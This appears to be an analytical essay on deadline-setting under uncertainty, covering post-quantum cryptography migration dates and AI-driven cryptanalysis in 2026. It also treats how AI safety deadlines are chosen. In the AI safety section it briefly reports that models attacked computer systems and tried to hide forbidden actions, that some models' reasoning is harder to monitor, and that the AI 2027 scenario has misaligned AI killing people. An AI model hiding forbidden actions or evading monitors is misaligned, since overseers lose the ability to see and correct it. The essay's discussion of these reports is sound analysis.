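Small probabilities are hard to check against outcomes, so critics of threshold planning can object that a 1% or 5% probability for a new technology is only a guess. Forecasters can answer by showing that events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but this takes many forecasts. Someone who makes 30 independent 1% forecasts has a 74% chance of seeing none come true if the real rate is 1%, and a 40% chance if it is 3%. Thirty forecasts therefore cannot reliably reveal a threefold error, and an organisation preparing for the first cryptographically relevant quantum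 computer (CRQC) has only one such event to check. Errors are easier to detect in 10% forecasts, which is a reason to plan around the date when the probability reaches 10% rather than 1%, if the costs allow it.

The recent record for AI suggests that people set the early chances too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by December 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. When more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median forecast for such a result was about 2054.

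One or two surprises prove little, since some events with 4% or 7% odds should happen, but they should lower trust in the model that produced the odds. Suppose a planner is 80% confident in a model that gives an event a 4% chance, and puts the other 20% on faster progress, which would make the chance 40%. If the event happens, the weights become 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the planner's confidence in the model should fall to about 29%.

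A forecaster can allow for model errors in advance, but has to allow for them in both directions. In August, Lifland and Halstead each made their forecasts later than the model's to account for unknown factors. Lifland had good reason, because an earlier model had been too fast. But the next surprise was in the opposite direction, and a planner concerned with the early tail would have wanted some allowance for dates earlier than the model's as well as later ones.

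### Forecasters with something to gain

Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, and Piani works there. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), which they wrote, discloses that the company sells quantum-safe security products. Customers have more reason to buy these products if a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) looks close. The experts supply the probabilities, but Mosca and Piani choose whom to ask and how to present the answers. Many of the experts also work on quantum computers and may be too optimistic about their own field.

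A planner can test how much such bias would matter by excluding all six experts who gave more than 70% and counting every other answer at the bottom of its band. The average for the remaining 20 is then (7 × 0 + 6 × 5 + 7 × 30) ÷ 20 = 12%. Even under these harsh assumptions, the ten-year risk is above 10%, though the 10% date would move later, to about 2035.

A stake in the outcome doesn't always make a forecaster less accurate. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. But superforecasters don't expect the slowest progress on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success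 was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

The evidence can also come from an interested party. Mother Jones notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. A planner who distrusts the November report can instead use Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave a 23% chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027. That is still more than twice a 10% tolerance.

### Questions about the wrong event

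A well-made forecast may cover a different event from the one a planner needs to prepare for. The quantum survey covers only machines that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Many websites, messaging systems and cryptocurrencies depend instead on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a smaller machine could break. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, calls RSA-2048 a misguided benchmark for this reason. The 24-hour limit also excludes a machine that takes a week. Both choices make the survey's dates too late for an organisation that relies on elliptic curves.

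Today's encryption could also be broken without a quantum computer. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in some current cryptography, eight technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum methods. The invented forecast gives a 7.5% chance of a CRQC by the end of 2030. If there were also an independent 5% chance that someone would break the same encryption by other means by then, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.925 × 0.95, or about 12%. A planner with a 10% tolerance would then have to be ready by the start of 2030 or earlier, instead of the start of 2031.

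A different problem with AI forecasts is that their dates can depend on unstated assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its members had partly assumed different things. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. People deciding whether to pause AI need that forecast because it shows how much time they have if nobody acts. A university planning its courses would want a forecast that includes the chance of a pause, which would give later dates.

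### How wrong the estimate has to be

Defenders of threshold planning reply that a planner needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold. Ivezic makes this argument about the 28% and 49% averages. He says security chiefs who learned that their firewall might become useless by 2036 would start replacing it at once, whether the chance was 28% or 49%.

The argument works well for deciding whether to begin, and it also settles some disputes about AI. Erdil's median for full automation is about 12 years later than the AI Futures Project's dates for top-expert AI, but he gives a 20% chance of superhuman AI before 2029, which exceeds a 10% tolerance. A planner with that tolerance should be ready by the start of 2028 at the latest on Erdil's figures, and now on the AI Futures Project's.

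It works less well for choosing the deadline itself. The estimate and the threshold are always close at the deadline, so a modest error can change the answer. On the invented forecast, the deadline moves by one year if every cumulative probability is wrong by these factors:

| Tolerance | Deadline | A year later if estimates are too high by a factor of | A year earlier if estimates are too low by a factor of |
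|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start of 2028 | 1.5 | More than 2 |
| 5% | Start of 2030 | 1.5 | More than 1.43 |
| 10% | Start of 2031 | 1.35 | More than 1.33 |

Nobody can estimate the probability of a CRQC arriving by a given year to within a third, so the forecast alone can't justify choosing 2031 over 2030 or 2032. Even larger errors move the deadline fairly little where the forecast probability rises steeply. If the true probabilities are half the estimates, the 10% deadline moves only to the start of 2032. If they are a tenth of the estimates, the 1% deadline falls three years later and the 10% deadline at least six.

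The deadline is much more sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities when the forecast is flat. If the threat has a 2% chance of arriving each year from 2027, a planner who tolerates a 10% cumulative risk must be ready by the start of 2032. If the true chance is 1% a year, the deadline moves to 2037, and if it is 4%, to 2029.

A small error in the deadline usually adds little to the expected cost. In the earlier example with $30 million of yearly upkeep and a $1 billion loss, the best deadline was the start of 2030, at an expected cost of $245 million. Finishing a year too early or too late raises that to $255 million, because near the best date the change in upkeep almost offsets the change in expected loss. Finishing five years too late raises it to $445 million.

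## How the deadlines for replacing cryptography were set

Post-quantum migration is a good test of which planning rule institutions follow, because many governments and companies have set dates for the same kind of work against the same threat. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts that many milestones in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier dates. At the end of November 2026, the main deadlines in the United States and Britain were:

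| Set by | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Memorandum 10 | 2035 | Migration of the federal government |
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | 2028 | A migration plan |
| NCSC | 2031 | Highest-priority systems |
| NCSC | 2035 | Complete migration |
| NIST | After 2030 | Old methods allowed only at the user's own risk |
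| NIST | After 2035 | Old methods prohibited |
| US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 31 December 2030 | Key establishment on priority federal systems |
| OMB | 31 December 2031 | Digital signatures on the same systems |
| Google | 2029 | Its own migration |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | Its own migration, including signatures |
| Microsoft | 2029 | Critical products and services |

None of these dates came with a probability, so outsiders have to infer the rule behind each one from the reasons officials and companies gave and from what changed their minds.

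### Governments and 2035

National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in May 2022, set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as was feasible by 2035. Because the goal was limited to what was feasible, the date was mainly a judgement about how fast agencies could work, and only loosely a forecast of when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) would arrive.

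The NSA reasoned similarly that year when it listed the post-quantum methods it would eventually require for national security systems, which carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. Rob Joyce, its cybersecurity director, wanted owners of these systems to plan and budget, but said "we don't want to get ahead of the standards process", according to HS Today's *NSA Releases Future Quantum-Resistant (QR) Algorithm Requirements for National Security Systems*. The NSA told owners not to use the new methods on live networks until NIST and a testing partnership had vetted them, which was reasonable caution given that SIKE had been broken that summer.

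NIST proposed its own dates in a draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), and kept them in the final report of October 2026. After 2030 it will "deprecate" the vulnerable methods, meaning that data owners may keep using them but must assess the risk and decide for themselves. After 2035 it will disallow them. Help Net Security reports that NIST advises starting now because earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years and because data that attackers are already recording is at risk.

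NIST issued its first standards in August 2024, a little over 11 years before the end of 2035, which is close to the fast end of that historical range. Between the draft and the final report, quantum experts raised their estimates of the risk, and researchers cut the size of the machine an attack would need. NIST kept both years, which suggests that its dates depend more on how long the work takes than on when experts expect the threat.

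Britain's plan also looks like a work schedule. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NCSC urges large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the transition by 2035. Hive Systems' *AI Encryption Warning*, a security company's blog post, gives a 2031 date for the most important systems. The second stage therefore lasts three years and the third four, and the dates allow time for organisations that have not yet listed the cryptography they use.

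### Earlier dates for sensitive federal systems

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace their cryptography faster. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), lists deadlines of 2030 or 2031 for high-value assets, depending on the use. Under the order, the Commerce Department has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot migration.

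According to MeriTalk, OMB, the White House budget office, applied the 2030 deadline to priority systems, which are high-value assets, high-impact systems, systems with highly sensitive data and any others that an agency thinks a CRQC would be particularly likely to threaten. Remaining systems have until 2035, and national security systems follow the NSA's rules. The order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 only for the priority systems, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that it moved the federal deadline.

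Agencies have to replace key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, a year before signatures. That sequence makes sense against attackers who record traffic now and decrypt it later. The years themselves are less directly tied to the threat. According to a PostQuantum article on *NIST IR 8547* (2024), updated in June 2026, the order in effect turned NIST's proposed 2030 deprecation date into a compliance deadline, and OMB told agencies to align their plans with NIST's timeline. NIST had proposed in 2024 to start discouraging use on that date, but work on the most sensitive systems now has to be finished by then.

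The deadline for post-quantum key exchange will be hard to meet. Help Net Security notes that agencies have until 2 January 2030 to support TLS 1.3, the version of the web's main security protocol that can carry this key exchange. An agency that takes until then will have less than a year to put the new key exchange into service. Some parts of the government are aiming for an earlier date. The Department of War wants encryption software that it can install without changing hardware, and ExecutiveGov gives the department's target as the end of 2029.

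### The companies' 2029 targets

Google announced its date in the spring of 2026. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, it attributed the change to progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of what an attack would require. Google also hoped that an ambitious date would hurry the rest of the industry.

Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, gave congressional staff a fuller explanation in November. She said that Google set 2029 as its target because past transitions took more than a decade, although they were simpler, and quantum computing is advancing quickly. Neither her explanation nor the announcement included a prediction that a CRQC would arrive in 2029. A company that wants to be safe in 2030 has to finish replacing its cryptography by the end of 2029, even if it thinks a CRQC in 2030 is unlikely, which is why Wiggers defined Q-Day by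 the risk an organisation will accept.

Cloudflare (2026) followed on 7 April, reasoning from how early an attack might come rather than when one is most likely. It argued that hardware, error correction and software are separate fronts and that progress on each multiplies progress on the others. Several kinds of quantum computer had also come closer to working at scale, so a planner who ignored the danger would have to believe that all of them would fail. Cloudflare added that the technology chief of IBM's Quantum Safe business could not rule out attacks on especially valuable targets as early as 2029.

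Google's 2029 deadline could mean the start or the end of the year. EFF, a digital rights organisation, counted 33 months to the deadline, which puts it at the beginning of 2029, but a company could also meet it by finishing that December. On the invented forecast used earlier, the chance of being too late is 1.5% at the start of 2029 and 3.5% at the end.

Microsoft revised its schedule on 30 June. *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mark Russinovich, a senior technology executive at the company, said critical products and services would move to quantum-safe cryptography by 2029. He cited advances in quantum research, the extra cost and risk of delay, and American and French guidance to protect some high-risk systems as early as 2030. Microsoft therefore based its date partly on dates set by others. This helps with coordination, but it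 also means that three companies choosing 2029 does not provide three independent estimates of the risk.

### Why Google moved signatures up its list

For years most organisations worked on key exchange first, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Cloudflare explains that if a CRQC is far off, switching to post-quantum signatures adds effort but no protection.

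A nearer date changes the order of work. Suppose that replacing either kind of cryptography takes four years, and that encrypted data must stay secret for ten. By Mosca's inequality, the latest safe start dates are:

| CRQC arrives in | Key exchange | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2021 | 2031 |
| 2030 | 2016 | 2026 |

Replacing key exchange was overdue under either forecast. The earlier forecast mainly affects signatures, moving their replacement from the next decade to this year. Google said it had put authentication services first because signatures must be replaced before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists.

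Decrypting old traffic reveals secrets, while forging a signature lets an attacker log in as an administrator or send out malicious software as an official update. Cloudflare points out that the attacker needs to find only one trusted key that its owner forgot to replace.

Cloudflare inferred from Google's new priorities that Google was worried about a CRQC as soon as 2030. The inference is plausible, since Google builds quantum computers and knows more than it publishes. But Google had also already added post-quantum protection to Chrome and its cloud services, so it may have changed priorities simply because much of that work was done.

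### Past transitions and present progress

Migration can take longer than NIST's 10 to 20 years. Qryptonic (2025), which sells post-quantum services, cites a NIST paper in which the complete change from the encryption method Triple DES to its successor, AES, took 23 years. At that speed, the present migration would end in 2047. NIST also expects this migration to be much larger than earlier ones, because every public-key method has to be replaced.

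Replacing the last few systems takes much of the time. EFF recalls that payment terminals in shops were among the last to stop using SHA-1, and expects hardware with built-in certificates to be late again. Equipment that monitors power grids or runs pipelines is likely to be late too, and some of it can't be upgraded. Operators can put extra protection around an old device while they find the money to replace it.

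The move to post-quantum key exchange on the web has gone much faster. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching the company used post-quantum encryption. The share passed 65% in April 2026 and stood at 73% in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

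The gains have slowed from about three percentage points a month to one. At that rate, the remaining 27 points would take until early 2029, and the last points usually take longest. The 73% figure also overstates progress, because browsers update themselves and because it counts only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Only 18% of origin servers, the websites' own computers behind Cloudflare, support the new methods. EFF found that measurements vary widely, but that at most about four in ten websites offered post-quantum key exchange in the spring.

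Work on replacing digital signatures has barely started. In December, the connections that Cloudflare counted as protected still relied on certificates signed with the old algorithms to verify who was at the other end.

### Narula's calculation for Bitcoin

The risk depends on the chance of missing the deadline as well as on when a CRQC appears. In the Bitcoin estimate mentioned earlier, Narula multiplied a 10% chance that a CRQC appears by 2030 (*A*) by a 50% chance that Bitcoin has not upgraded in time (*B*), which gives a 5% chance of both.

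The 10% figure comes from a remark by one Google researcher, not from a result. Narula at first attributed a 10% chance by 2029 to Google's paper on attacking elliptic curves and had to correct her post, which shows how quickly such a figure can gain authority.

The 50% comes from Bitcoin's history. Its last major rule change, Taproot, took three years and ten months from proposal to activation, and many wallets and exchanges took months or years more to support it. A post-quantum upgrade would need a similar rule change and then new wallet software, after which millions of owners would have to move their coins. If someone had formally proposed the change in April 2026, when Narula wrote, it would have taken effect in February 2030 at Taproot's pace. She calls her 50% really generous, and these dates support that view. With *B* at 90%, the risk is 9%.

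Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if *B* is the chance of being unprepared *given* that a CRQC comes by 2030. Visible progress in quantum computing might lower *B* by frightening Bitcoin's users into agreeing, but a CRQC that arrived in 2028 would raise it by leaving them less time.

Narula gives the web's security protocol a *B* close to zero. If it were 2%, the same 10% forecast would imply a risk of 0.2%, compared with 5% for Bitcoin. Two systems with the same forecast and target year can therefore face very different risks. Bitcoin's users cannot change *A*, the 10% forecast. To keep the total risk below 1%, they would have to bring *B* below 10%, and Narula concludes that the design work should have priority now. She admits that moving too soon could lock Bitcoin into a poor choice of signature.

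### December 2026

All of these deadlines rested on the expectation that a quantum computer would be what broke today's cryptography. During 2026, AI models began to find other ways to break it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used a model not released to the public to weaken HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method, and to improve attacks on a cut-down version of AES. Neither result affected a system in use. Hive Systems reports that in September an Anthropic researcher had Claude rewrite existing factoring software for graphics chips, then used that software to break an 896-bit RSA key. RSA-2048 is still far beyond this approach, but Hive thinks anyone with a data centre of such chips could now break RSA-1024.

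On 30 November Anthropic published a more worrying result about lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards (ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures). Anthropic said the method posed no practical danger but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. Twenty-one independent cryptographers reviewed the work and judged the attack theoretical. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

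Two days later the US government disclosed that AI companies had made a separate discovery in cryptography already in wide use. The NSA described this discovery and quantum computing together as a significant threat, and urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. It told them to list the cryptography they depend on and to prioritize the signatures that protect firmware, the software built into a device, because those signatures may be impossible to change after purchase. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

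On the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber director issued a calmer joint statement for everyone else. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. They asked industry to modernise quickly but, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes, named no algorithms and set no new dates. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, also applied different tolerances for risk to different organisations. He told those with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated dependencies to speed up, and advised most others to take "a measured approach".

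OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice research and were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld the methods. They said they were bringing forward their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

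The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies indicated in their statement that they would continue the work, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and a pause would not stop adversaries from looking.

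Cloudflare also moved its target, from 2029 to the end of 2027, citing both quantum computers and AI research. IT-Administrator's *Cloudflare und Chrome drücken beim Quantenschutz aufs Gas* lists the new steps: core components by the end of 2026, readiness to issue Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and protected internal and external interfaces in the second quarter. With these new certificates, a browser can check a short proof that a certificate is in a trusted register, so websites don't have to send several large signatures with every connection. Under the earlier plan, which Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* described in April, visitors were to get these certificates by mid-2027 and some business products were to wait until 2028, so the new plan saves most of its time in the later steps.

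### Deadlines built on one route to the threat

The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Someone with enough skill could have found them in 2022, when the US government chose 2035 as its deadline. Tracking the number of qubits would not have revealed this risk, and the surveys of quantum experts did not cover it. A planner who set a deadline for exactly when the quantum risk reached the acceptable level left no margin for the risk that the cryptography would be broken in another way.

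Nobody outside a small group can say how much risk the new route adds. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. The best public evidence may be that OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what they found, cut years from their schedules. But their dates are a poor guide for others, because AI companies are unusually attractive targets and can rewrite their software faster than a hospital can.

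A second route can change which system breaks first. Planners had assumed that elliptic curves would be broken before RSA, because a quantum attack on them needs a smaller machine. In its December guidance, the NSA told operators to flag every elliptic curve except the two largest, but still allowed RSA-2048 on older systems. Hive Systems reports that Valsorda reads this as a sign that the common 256-bit curves may be weaker than people thought. Others reply that the NSA discouraged small curves years ago, and the agency has not confirmed his reading.

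Google acted on the small curves anyway. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, one of those curves. Website owners can switch to an authority with a larger conventional key, which might protect against a mathematical attack on small curves but not against a quantum computer. Switching takes weeks instead of years, so it can have its own deadline. An organisation that treated the whole problem as "quantum by 2030" might have missed this quick first step.

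The lattice research suggests that the replacement methods might fail too, in which case finishing the migration early achieves less. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, answered that companies which stopped migrating would be left with methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended combining several systems. Suppose, for illustration, that the old method has a 10% chance of failing by some date and the new one a 2% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail by then, leaving the combination insecure, is only 0.2%. They may not be independent, since an AI system able to break one method could also be able to break the other.

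In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. Organisations are choosing new methods anyway, and they are better off learning that a candidate is weak before everyone has installed it.

NSA officials also said in December that the ability to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. Buyers should look for devices with enough memory and processing power to take new methods later, which shortens the next migration. An organisation that needs four years to change its cryptography today, but could do it in one year next time, could wait for three more years of evidence before committing itself. It would also depend much less on having guessed the right threat.

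### Which rule the deadlines follow

Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey gives a way to compare the dates. Its averages put the chance of a CRQC by the end of 2035 at 28–49%. The table below works back from those figures, assuming either that the yearly probability is constant or that it rises steadily from zero:

| Work finished by the end of | Example | Chance that a CRQC has already arrived |
|---|---|---|
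| 2027 | Cloudflare's new target | 1–10% |
| 2029 | Google's target | 4–20% |
| 2030 | Key establishment on priority federal systems | 7–25% |
| 2031 | Signatures on those systems | 10–29% |
| 2035 | Remaining federal systems | 28–49% |

The ranges leave out attacks by ordinary computers and come from a survey conducted before the breakthroughs of spring 2026, so the real risks are probably higher.

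The 2035 deadlines mainly reflect how fast large institutions can change their cryptography. Officials justified the date by what was feasible, and NIST kept it when the forecasts moved. Of the deadlines, these are also the closest to a central estimate of when a CRQC will arrive, which may have made them easier to accept. On the optimistic averages, the chance of a CRQC passes 50% in 2036, and many organisations had long treated 2035 as the expected date.

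The 2030 and 2031 dates for sensitive US systems only partly follow threshold planning. Giving the most valuable systems an earlier deadline is consistent with that approach, because lateness would do more harm there. But the 2030 date came from NIST's existing timetable, and no official has said that 2029 would be too cautious or 2032 too risky.

The Google and Cloudflare targets fit threshold planning best. Both companies acted because an early CRQC had become harder to rule out, and both dates fall near the point where the risk estimated in the survey reaches 10%. Neither published a risk tolerance, so this is an inference about their reasoning. Cloudflare's second change supports it, because if 2029 had been the earliest the company could finish, it could not have promised eight months later to finish in 2027. It had been weighing the risk against the drawbacks of hurrying, and it accepted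 more of those drawbacks when the risk rose.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have set their targets, both in the first half of 2027, on a different basis. Once a weakness is known, there is little left to forecast, so the deadline becomes the earliest date by which engineers can finish the work.

None of these institutions gave a most likely year as its reason, but their dates imply very different ratios of the cost of a year of exposure to the cost of a year of early readiness. By the formula for a price per year, finishing at the end of 2029 makes sense if that ratio is between about 4 and 21, while finishing at the end of 2035 makes sense only if it is between about 1 and 2.6. The lower range may be right for an agency's room-booking system. A hospital that has to keep patients' records secret for decades would surely put the ratio higher, and for its records Britain's final date of 2035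 is much too late.

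## How deadlines are set for AI safety

The best-known date in AI safety comes from the title of *AI 2027*, a story the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a leading American company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by December. In one ending, the AI race continues and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be safe. Kokotajlo introduced the story as highly uncertain and hoped it would help people prepare, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

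### Why 2027

Work on the first draft began in January 2024. The two authors with the best-recorded forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave these medians for AI at the level of top human experts:

| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, press reports of a delay | December 2030 | January 2035 |

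By the time the work ended, 2027 was therefore no longer anyone's median, though it had been Kokotajlo's at the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would be annoying. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that moving the events by even a year would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team considered 2027 at least close to the most likely year.

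Lifland also described a problem with building a story from the most likely events. Suppose something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. For this reason, the team tried not to make the story too normal, and Lifland thinks they should have gone further.

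The title of AI 2027 drew more attention to the year than the team had expected. Lifland, a co-author, was glad that many readers began to take the early arrival of advanced AI seriously, but some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed that it wasn't the team's median forecast. The team had included a second ending partly to avoid seeming too sure of the first.

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his prediction to a later date. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of The Guardian's story, reported that the predicted date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s.

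AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027. Some newspapers had attributed the default dates on the project's forecasting website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's assumptions, so part of the reported delay was the difference between their forecasts. Kokotajlo's own median had moved later, but it moved earlier again in April. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had put off preparing because of the January headlines had by then lost ten months.

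### Dates for treaties, research and audits

People who do set deadlines for AI safety have chosen them in very different ways:

| Who | What is due | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Colbourn | A global treaty banning superintelligent AI | 2026 | Threshold of 10% |
| Google DeepMind's safety researchers | Safeguards that developers can apply quickly | Whenever needed | An unstated threshold: powerful AI is "plausible" by 2030 |
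| Anthropic's interpretability team | Research that improves safety | Mostly within 18 months | Neither: current problems |
| White House and six companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Apparently neither: an administrative schedule |
| White House and six companies | Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Apparently neither: an administrative schedule |
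| António Guterres | A global framework for managing AI risks | November 2027 | Apparently neither: a diplomatic target |

The clearest case of threshold planning is Greg Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026), which argued that the date by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 10% chance of arriving should replace the median date as both the headline and the deadline for a treaty. Colbourn combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, which gave AGI roughly a 10% chance of arriving before 2027. Colbourn accepted that other forecasts put the 10% date in 2027, but thought this made the situation only slightly less urgent.

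The 10% is the probability that AGI arrives, not that it causes a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe accepts a 9% risk of one by using this deadline, while someone who puts that chance at 10% accepts a 1% risk. One reader thought both probabilities were below 10%, which would put the combined risk below 1%.

Another reader objected that the forecasts were about the wrong event. One of the Metaculus questions defined weak AGI as a system that could pass a conversation test, solve a set of language puzzles, answer school mathematics questions and play a video game. Colbourn answered that a single system able to do all four would be general enough to do much else. The reader replied that a developer could train one network on those four tasks without making it good at anything else. Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody seemed to be doing it.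 The objection is a good one, since a forecast of when AI will pass these four tests is weak support for a treaty deadline.

A third reader put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. That figure was hard to defend even before AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September. But 2026 is ending without a treaty, and Colbourn's deadline never gave governments enough time to negotiate one.

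*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids that difficulty by using a condition instead of a date. Under this draft treaty, countries would prevent the creation of superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Countries can write such a rule without forecasting when AI will arrive, but they still have to sign it in time and agree on what counts as safe.

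Google DeepMind researchers set no deadline for finishing safety work in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They were highly uncertain about dates but found it plausible that by 2030 developers would build AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They wanted an "anytime" approach, in which developers could put safeguards in place quickly if they became necessary, so they focused on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train AI.

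This changes the lead time but does not determine the deadline. If a safeguard takes two weeks to install, its owner can wait for a much later warning than an organisation with a four-year migration. However, Shah and colleagues thought that AI might speed up its own development enough to leave people very little time to notice and react. Two weeks could then be too slow. They expected AI to take over some of the safety work.

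The reasoning resembles threshold planning, but without a stated probability. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a public summary, says that people must take even a small possibility of harm seriously. "Plausible by 2030" could mean 5% or 40%, so outsiders cannot work out how much risk the approach accepts.

In December 2025 another DeepMind team made a similar choice. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues reported that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer AI models. They were instead choosing problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, and measuring their progress with experiments.

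Anthropic's interpretability team, which also studies what happens inside AI models, changed its priorities a year later. The team had long aimed to understand models completely, but it now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, meaning by June 2028 at the latest (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's main reasons concern present problems, so this approach is closest to acting on warning signs. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lifland and colleagues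 forecast that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, in which case work that produces results in June 2028 could come too late.

There is less evidence of how the official dates were chosen. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the two White House dates, putting into practice voluntary commitments from September. The dates look like a work schedule, since one falls at the end of a year and the other at the end of a month, and a company can plausibly hire an auditor in four weeks.

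UN Secretary-General Guterres called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A year is very fast for international negotiations, but according to the November forecasts, the framework could still come after the AI it is meant to govern.

### No algorithm to install

An organisation replacing its cryptography knows it has to list its systems, install the standardised methods and switch off the old ones, so a manager can order engineers to do this by 2031. Misaligned AI has no agreed remedy, and a manager cannot order engineers to discover one by a set date. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers.

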